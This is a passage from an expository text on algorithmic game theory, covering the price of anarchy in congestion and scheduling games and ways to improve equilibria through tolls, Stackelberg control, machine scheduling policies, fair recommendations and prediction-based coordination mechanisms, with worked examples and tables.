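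On identical resources with linear costs, both rules send each player to the least loaded resource it can use. Suppose there are eight resources. Four players who can use any of them take four different ones. Two players who can use only those four then take two of them, and a last player who can use only those two takes one. The final loads are 3, 2, 1, 1 and four zeros, for a total cost of 15. The optimal assignment gives each of the seven players a separate resource, for a total cost of 7. In longer versions of this halving pattern, the ratio of the total cost to the optimal cost approaches 3. Bilò and Vinci reach a ratio of 4.0009 by shrinking the set of resources more slowly, over 10^13 rounds. The best known upper bound for unweighted players is about 4.055.

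### How fragile the worst equilibria are

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, studied unweighted congestion games with a given number of players and a given class of convex, nondecreasing cost functions. They proved that if an equilibrium attains the worst ratio of equilibrium to optimal total cost for its class, each player's cost would stay exactly the same if that player alone switched to its strategy in the optimal assignment, so players have no reason to prefer their equilibrium strategies.

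The proof of the 5/2 bound adds up the players' equilibrium conditions, so the ratio can equal 5/2 only if every player is indifferent to switching. In the three-player game with a ratio of 15/6, for example, each player's cost is 5 and would still be 5 after switching.

Hill and colleagues measure the strength of these preferences by the *stability margin* S. To find it, take the extra cost each player would incur by moving alone to its strategy in the best assignment, add up these amounts, and divide by the total cost in equilibrium. With affine costs, including S in the earlier proof gives (1 + S)·C(x) ≤ (5/3)·C(y) + (1/3)·C(x), so the ratio is at most

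(5/3)/(2/3 + S).

This bound falls from 2.5 at S = 0 to 2.17 at S = 0.1 and reaches 1 at S = 1. Earlier work had found a bound of this form. Hill and colleagues compute tighter bounds for some values of S with a linear program, but the program's size grows exponentially with the number of players.

They conclude that worst-case equilibria need finely tuned costs, are probably rare, and may disappear if players randomise among equally good options. This conclusion applies only to games that attain the worst ratio exactly. In Game 1 with B's cost raised to 4.01, all four players strictly prefer A, so they have no equally good options to randomise among. The stability margin is only 0.02/16, or about 0.001, but the total cost is 33% above the minimum.

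## Changing the rules to improve equilibria

A designer who wants a better equilibrium can change what players pay, control part of the load, or change the order in which machines serve jobs. These methods differ in how much the designer must know about the players.

### Tolls

In Game 1, a nonatomic player on A ignores the delay it causes others there. A toll equal to that delay makes the player take it into account. One more unit on a resource with load x raises the delay by c′(x) for each of the x units, so the toll is x · c′(x). On A, the toll is x, so a player there faces a delay plus toll of x + x = 2x. This equals B's delay of 4 when x = 2, so the best split becomes the equilibrium and the total delay falls from 16 to 12.

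The same toll works for any set of resources. The integral of c(t) + t · c′(t) from 0 to x is x · c(x), so the potential of the tolled game equals the total delay. The split with the lowest total delay is therefore an equilibrium, and if x · c(x) is convex on every resource, every equilibrium has this minimum total delay.

Whether the players gain depends on how the toll revenue is used. In Game 1, players on A now have a delay of 2 and pay a toll of 2, so everyone's cost is still 4. The only gain is the revenue of 4. If the operator shares it equally, each unit of load gets 1 back.

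A toll can make everyone worse off if nobody returns the revenue. Suppose A costs x, B costs 2x + 2, and the load is slightly above 1. The best split puts a little load on B, and keeping it there requires a toll of about 1 on A. Everyone's total cost is then about 2 instead of about 1. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks*, cite a proof that a factor of 2 is the worst case for affine costs. On parallel resources, this bound holds because 2a_r·x_r + b_r has the same value μ on every resource in use in the best split, so each of these resources has a delay between μ/2 and μ. Tolls only need to raise every resource to the highest of these delays, which at most doubles anyone's cost.

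The toll x · c′(x) varies with the load, so an operator who wants a fixed toll normally has to know the demand. Affine costs are an exception. If b_max is the largest of the constants b_r, a fixed toll of (b_max − b_r)/2 makes players compare a_r·x_r + b_r/2, which is half the marginal cost that a planner would compare. The equilibrium is then optimal at every demand. In Game 1, this toll is 2 on A and nothing on B. Players pay it even when it isn't needed, such as at a load of 1, where everyone would use A without it.

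### Controlling part of the load

An operator may be able to assign some of the load directly, such as its own vehicles or customers who let it choose for them. The remaining players then respond to that assignment. Theorists call the operator's plan a Stackelberg strategy, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a market in which a leader moves first.

One such plan for parallel resources starts from the best split. The leader fills resources to their loads in this split, in decreasing order of their cost there, until its own load runs out. In Game 1, B costs 4 and A costs 2 in the best split, so the leader starts with B. If it controls half of the load, it puts 2 units on B, the other 2 go to A, and the total cost is 12. If it controls a quarter, it puts 1 unit on B, the other 3 go to A, and the total cost is 13.

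If nonatomic players have the same menu and the leader controls a fraction α of the total load D, the total cost is at most 1/α times the minimum. To prove this, suppose the outcome differs from the best split, and let L be the followers' cost.

1. The followers have just enough load to fill the gaps that the leader left. Since the outcome is not the best split, some resource r with a gap stays below its best load.
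2. Resource r costs at least L, or followers would move there. In the best split it has more load, so it costs at least L there too.
3. The leader filled the most expensive resources first, so all of its load is on resources that cost at least L in the best split. The best split therefore costs at least αD · L.
4. If everyone pays L in the outcome, the total is D · L, which is at most 1/α times as much. Any resource that costs more than L holds only the leader's load, at no more than its cost in the best split, and this brings the ratio closer to 1.

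No plan can guarantee a total cost below 1/α times the optimum for all cost functions. Suppose the total load is 1 and B always costs 1, while A costs 0 until its load is just below 1 − α, then rises steeply to cost 1 at a load of 1 − α. Even if the leader puts all its load on B, the followers fill A until it costs 1, so the total cost is 1. A planner who controlled all the load could put slightly more than α on B and the rest on A, for a total cost of about α.

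### Serving jobs in a fixed order

Immorlica, Li and colleagues (2006), in *Coordination Mechanisms for Selfish Scheduling*, object that many algorithms for tolls and Stackelberg strategies assume global knowledge of the system. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, in *Coordination Mechanisms*, had proposed a local remedy, in which the designer gives each machine a scheduling policy before the jobs are known. The policy can depend only on the jobs that choose that machine, and it may order or delay them but not speed them up. A job's cost becomes its own finishing time, instead of the time when its machine finishes all its jobs.

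Suppose the identical machines of Game 2 serve their longest jobs first. In the equilibrium with loads 6, 3 and 3, the two jobs of size 3 share a machine and one of them finishes at time 6. That job would go ahead of the small jobs on either of the other machines and finish at time 3, so it moves, and the bad assignment is no longer an equilibrium.

In general, the longest job runs first on whichever machine it chooses, so it can ignore all the others. The second longest only has to consider the longest, and so on. The jobs therefore end up where the heaviest-first rule would put them, and Ronald Graham proved that this rule's makespan is at most 4/3 − 1/(3m) times OPT on m machines. Jobs of sizes 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 on three machines attain the bound, with a makespan of 11 against an OPT of 9.

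When machines tie, jobs could still randomise and collide. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati prevent this by adding tiny delays so that every finishing time on a machine ends in that machine's own digit. With nine machines, a job due to finish on machine 8 at time 1.362 would be released at 1.368. No job is then indifferent between two machines, so the game has only one equilibrium, pure or mixed. The worst ratio falls from order log m/log log m to 4/3 − 1/(3m), plus an arbitrarily small term for the delays.

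Immorlica and colleagues compared the pure equilibria under four policies. The table gives their bounds on the ratio of makespan to OPT, updated with later results. Entries with a logarithm or marked "order" leave out constant factors.

| Machines | All jobs finish together | Random order | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 2 − 2/(m + 1) | 2 − 2/(m + 1) | 2 − 1/m | 4/3 − 1/(3m) |
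| different speeds | log m/log log m | log m/log log m | log m | between 1.54 and 1.58 |
| identical, different menus | log m/log log m | log m/log log m | log m | log m |
| unrelated | no limit | order m | order m | no limit |

Longest first, the best policy for identical machines, is one of the worst for unrelated ones. In the earlier example, each of two jobs needs time 1 on its own best machine and time T on the other. Suppose both are on the wrong machine and one considers moving back. Under longest first, it would have to wait for the other job, which takes T there, and would finish at T + 1 instead of T, so it stays. Under shortest first, it would finish at time 1, so it would move.

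The shortest-first rule has a ratio of at most m on m machines. Number the jobs by finishing time in equilibrium, and let p_i be the shortest time that job i needs on any machine. Job i finishes at most p_i later than job i−1. Otherwise it could finish sooner by moving to its fastest machine, where any job still unfinished when job i−1 ends would be longer than job i and would run after it. The makespan is therefore at most the sum of the p_i, and even an optimal schedule needs at least 1/m of this sum.

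When jobs can use different sets of machines, any fixed order that breaks ties the same way on all machines can lead to inefficient equilibria. Suppose there are eight jobs of size 1 and eight machines. Job 1 can use all the machines, job 2 the first seven, and so on down to job 8, which can use only the first. If lower-numbered jobs go first, there is an equilibrium in which jobs 1 to 4 take the first four machines, one each, jobs 5 and 6 queue on the first two, and jobs 7 and 8 queue on the first. The makespan is 4, but giving each job its own machine would achieve a makespan of 1. In larger versions with m machines, the ratio of the equilibrium makespan to the optimal makespan grows like log m.

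Policies can do better on unrelated machines if they also depend on how long a machine's jobs would take elsewhere. According to *An almost ideal coordination mechanism for unrelated machine scheduling* (2016), Azar and colleagues proved that policies that run each job without interruption have a ratio of at least order m without this information and at least order log m with it. Interrupting jobs and leaving machines idle can lower the ratio further, although both seem wasteful. *Inner Product Spaces for MinSum Coordination Mechanisms* (2010) cites a policy of this kind by Caragiannis with a ratio of order log m/log log m.

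Under shortest first, jobs that take turns making best responses reach an equilibrium within n rounds, even on unrelated machines. *Non-clairvoyant Scheduling Games* (2011) reports that they may never reach one under longest first on such machines. Immorlica and colleagues point out another weakness of longest first, which is that a job can get served sooner by adding useless work to itself.

### Recommending a fair assignment

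A coordinator can also propose an assignment without changing the costs. In *Fair Coordination in Strategic Scheduling*, Lee, Abate and colleagues (2025) ask when such a proposal can be both an equilibrium and fair. They consider weighted jobs on identical machines, where all jobs on the same machine finish at the same time.

One notion of fairness is that jobs of equal weight should have equal costs. Sometimes no equilibrium satisfies this, as with three equal jobs on two machines, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete. Another notion is that no job should envy a heavier one on another machine, that is, want to take its place. At most one equilibrium satisfies this, apart from swaps of equal jobs or machines, and an algorithm takes O(n log n) time to find it or determine that none exists. The search is easy because each machine must hold consecutive jobs from the list sorted by weight,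 so the algorithm only has to decide where to cut the list.

This kind of fairness can increase the makespan. In Game 2, the only equilibrium without such envy has loads 6, 3 and 3, and its makespan is the largest of any pure equilibrium. In the best assignment, every small job shares its machine with 3 units of other work, but the large jobs share theirs with only 1 unit, so the small jobs on other machines envy them.

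### Delays based on predicted demand

Coordination mechanisms also exist for nonatomic players. The designer may raise a resource's cost function but not lower it, and any increase that players incur counts towards the total cost because a delay cannot be refunded. If the designer does not know the demand, the possible gains are modest. For affine costs on parallel links, Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga found increases that bring the worst ratio below 4/3, and down to 1.19 for two links. The increases must include jumps, because continuous ones do not improve the worst case.

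In July 2025, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues added a prediction of the demand. Their rule, MinCharge, computes the best split for the predicted demand and the highest cost L on any resource in that split. Each resource whose cost is below L keeps its normal cost up to its load in the best split, and above that load its cost jumps to L. In Game 1 with a predicted load of 4, A costs x up to a load of 2 and about 4 just above it. Two units settle on A and two on B, for a total cost of 12, and nobody incurs the increase.

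If the prediction is correct, the equilibrium is always optimal. If it is too high, the ratio is at most 4/3, the same bound as without the rule. If it is too low, extra load can trigger the jumps, so that everyone has cost L. By the argument for tolls, every resource in use has cost at least L/2 in the best split, so the ratio is at most 2. They proved that no rule that is optimal for correct predictions can guarantee a ratio below 2 for wrong ones.

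A very small error can cause this loss, so they also designed a version that tolerates errors up to a chosen size. This version has higher jumps, which keep moderate amounts of extra load on the more expensive resources, where costs rise gradually. The table gives the ratio of the equilibrium's total cost to the minimum under both rules when A costs x, B costs 2x + 2, and the predicted demand is 2.

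| Actual demand | No rule | MinCharge | Version that tolerates errors up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.081 | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| 2 | 1.091 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 1.083 | 1.398 | 1.003 |
| 2.6 | 1.056 | 1.174 | 1.614 |

Without a rule, the loss in this game never exceeds 1/11, so MinCharge removes a loss of about 9% but risks one of 40% if demand is 5% higher than predicted. The tolerant version takes a larger prediction error to fail, but the loss is then greater. For two links with costs x and ax + b, its worst ratio is the larger of 2 and 1 + a.

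An October 2026 extension, *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, covers all congestion games, including those with different menus. For nonatomic players with affine costs, the designer chooses a number β between 1 and 2 to reflect confidence in the predicted demand. Each resource has a threshold load, above which its cost rises from a_r·x + b_r to β·a_r·x + b_r. The thresholds are the loads that minimise Σ (a_r·x_r²/2 + b_r·x_r/β) at the predicted demand. With β = 2, the threshold for A in Game 1 is 2, which is the best load. With β = 1.5, it is 8/3, which gives a total cost of 12.44.

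| β | Ratio if the prediction is right, at most | Ratio if it is wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1.2 | 1.190 | 1.563 |
| 1.414 | 1.094 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

The last column holds for every equilibrium. The middle column holds only for the equilibrium that the designer used to set the thresholds, and the game may have worse ones. Insisting that every equilibrium be optimal when the prediction is right can make the loss from a wrong prediction unbounded. The paper proves this for finite players with a small game:

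- Player 1 can use resource 1 or resource 2, which each cost as much as their load.
- Player 2 can use resource 2 alone, or resources 1 and 3 together. Resource 3 has a tiny cost ε.
- Player 3 can use only resource 3, but the prediction is that it will stay away.

The best assignment puts player 1 on resource 1 and player 2 on resource 2. If player 1 is on resource 2 and player 2 uses the pair, the total cost is ε higher, but neither player gains by moving. To remove this equilibrium without harming the best assignment, the designer has to raise the cost of resource 3 to at least 1. If only player 3 then turns up, its cost is at least 1 instead of ε. The example depends on a strategy that combines two resources. So does the paper's proof that, in some games, a rule that is optimal when predictions are correct falls back to a ratio of 4/3 after the slightest error. The designer can avoid this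 sudden loss on parallel links.

### Charging marginal contributions

The toll for nonatomic players can be adapted to players of positive size. Each player pays its own cost plus a toll equal to the cost it adds for the others on its resource. This sum is the amount by which the player's presence raises the total cost, so when a player moves, its payment changes by exactly as much as the total cost does. The total cost is therefore a potential function, and an assignment that minimizes it is always an equilibrium.

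In Game 1 with four unit players, each player's cost on A becomes x plus 1 for each of the x − 1 others there, or 2x − 1. This is 3 with two players on A and 5 with three, while B costs 4, so every equilibrium has two players on each resource. More generally, if unweighted players share a menu and x · c(x) is convex on every resource, the modified costs never decrease along a row of the cost table. Every equilibrium then minimizes the potential and therefore the total cost.

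When players have different menus, bad equilibria can remain despite the charges. In the earlier layered example with 15 unit jobs on identical machines, the total cost is 27 in the bad equilibrium and 15 at best. The charges raise a job's cost on a machine with load x from x to 2x − 1. Both amounts rise with the load, so each job still prefers the same machines, and the bad equilibrium remains at 1.8 times the optimal cost.

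The loss can be much larger when workloads differ. Li and Ma (2026), in *The Fixed-Server Locality Gap of Count–Load Assignment Games*, study clients, such as drones, that can send a computing task to a shared server or, in some cases, run it themselves at a fixed private cost. A server with n clients and total workload W contributes n · W to the total cost, multiplied by a constant for that server. This corresponds to every client waiting for all the work on its server, with each client's wait counting equally. A client with workload w that joins n others with total workload W pays

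W + (n + 1) · w,

times the server's constant. Of this, W + w is its own wait and n · w is the delay it causes the others.

Things can go wrong even in a small game that has one server with constant 1, a heavy client with workload 100 and ten light clients with workload 1 each. The cost of running its own task is 100 for the heavy client and 102 for each light client.

| On the server | Run their own tasks | Total cost |
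|---|---|---|
| heavy client | ten light clients | 100 + 10 · 102 = 1,120 |
| ten light clients | heavy client | 10 · 10 + 100 = 200 |

Both assignments are equilibria. In the first, the heavy client has a cost of 100 on the server and would have the same cost on its own. A light client that joined it would have a cost of 100 + 2 · 1 = 102, so it has no reason to move either. Replacing the heavy client with the light ones would lower the total cost by 920, but no client benefits from moving alone. With a workload of 10,000, a hundred light clients and private costs raised to match, the ratio of the two total costs grows from 5.6 to about 50.

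Li and Ma proved that if the largest workload is κ times the smallest and there are at most M servers, the worst-case price of anarchy is of order κ^(1 − 1/2^M) for fixed M. The exponent is 1/2 for one server, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three, so with more servers the worst case comes closer to growing in proportion to κ. The bound covers all menus, private costs and server constants. Li and Ma describe the games that attain this growth as deliberately adversarial and do not claim that such equilibria are common in practice.
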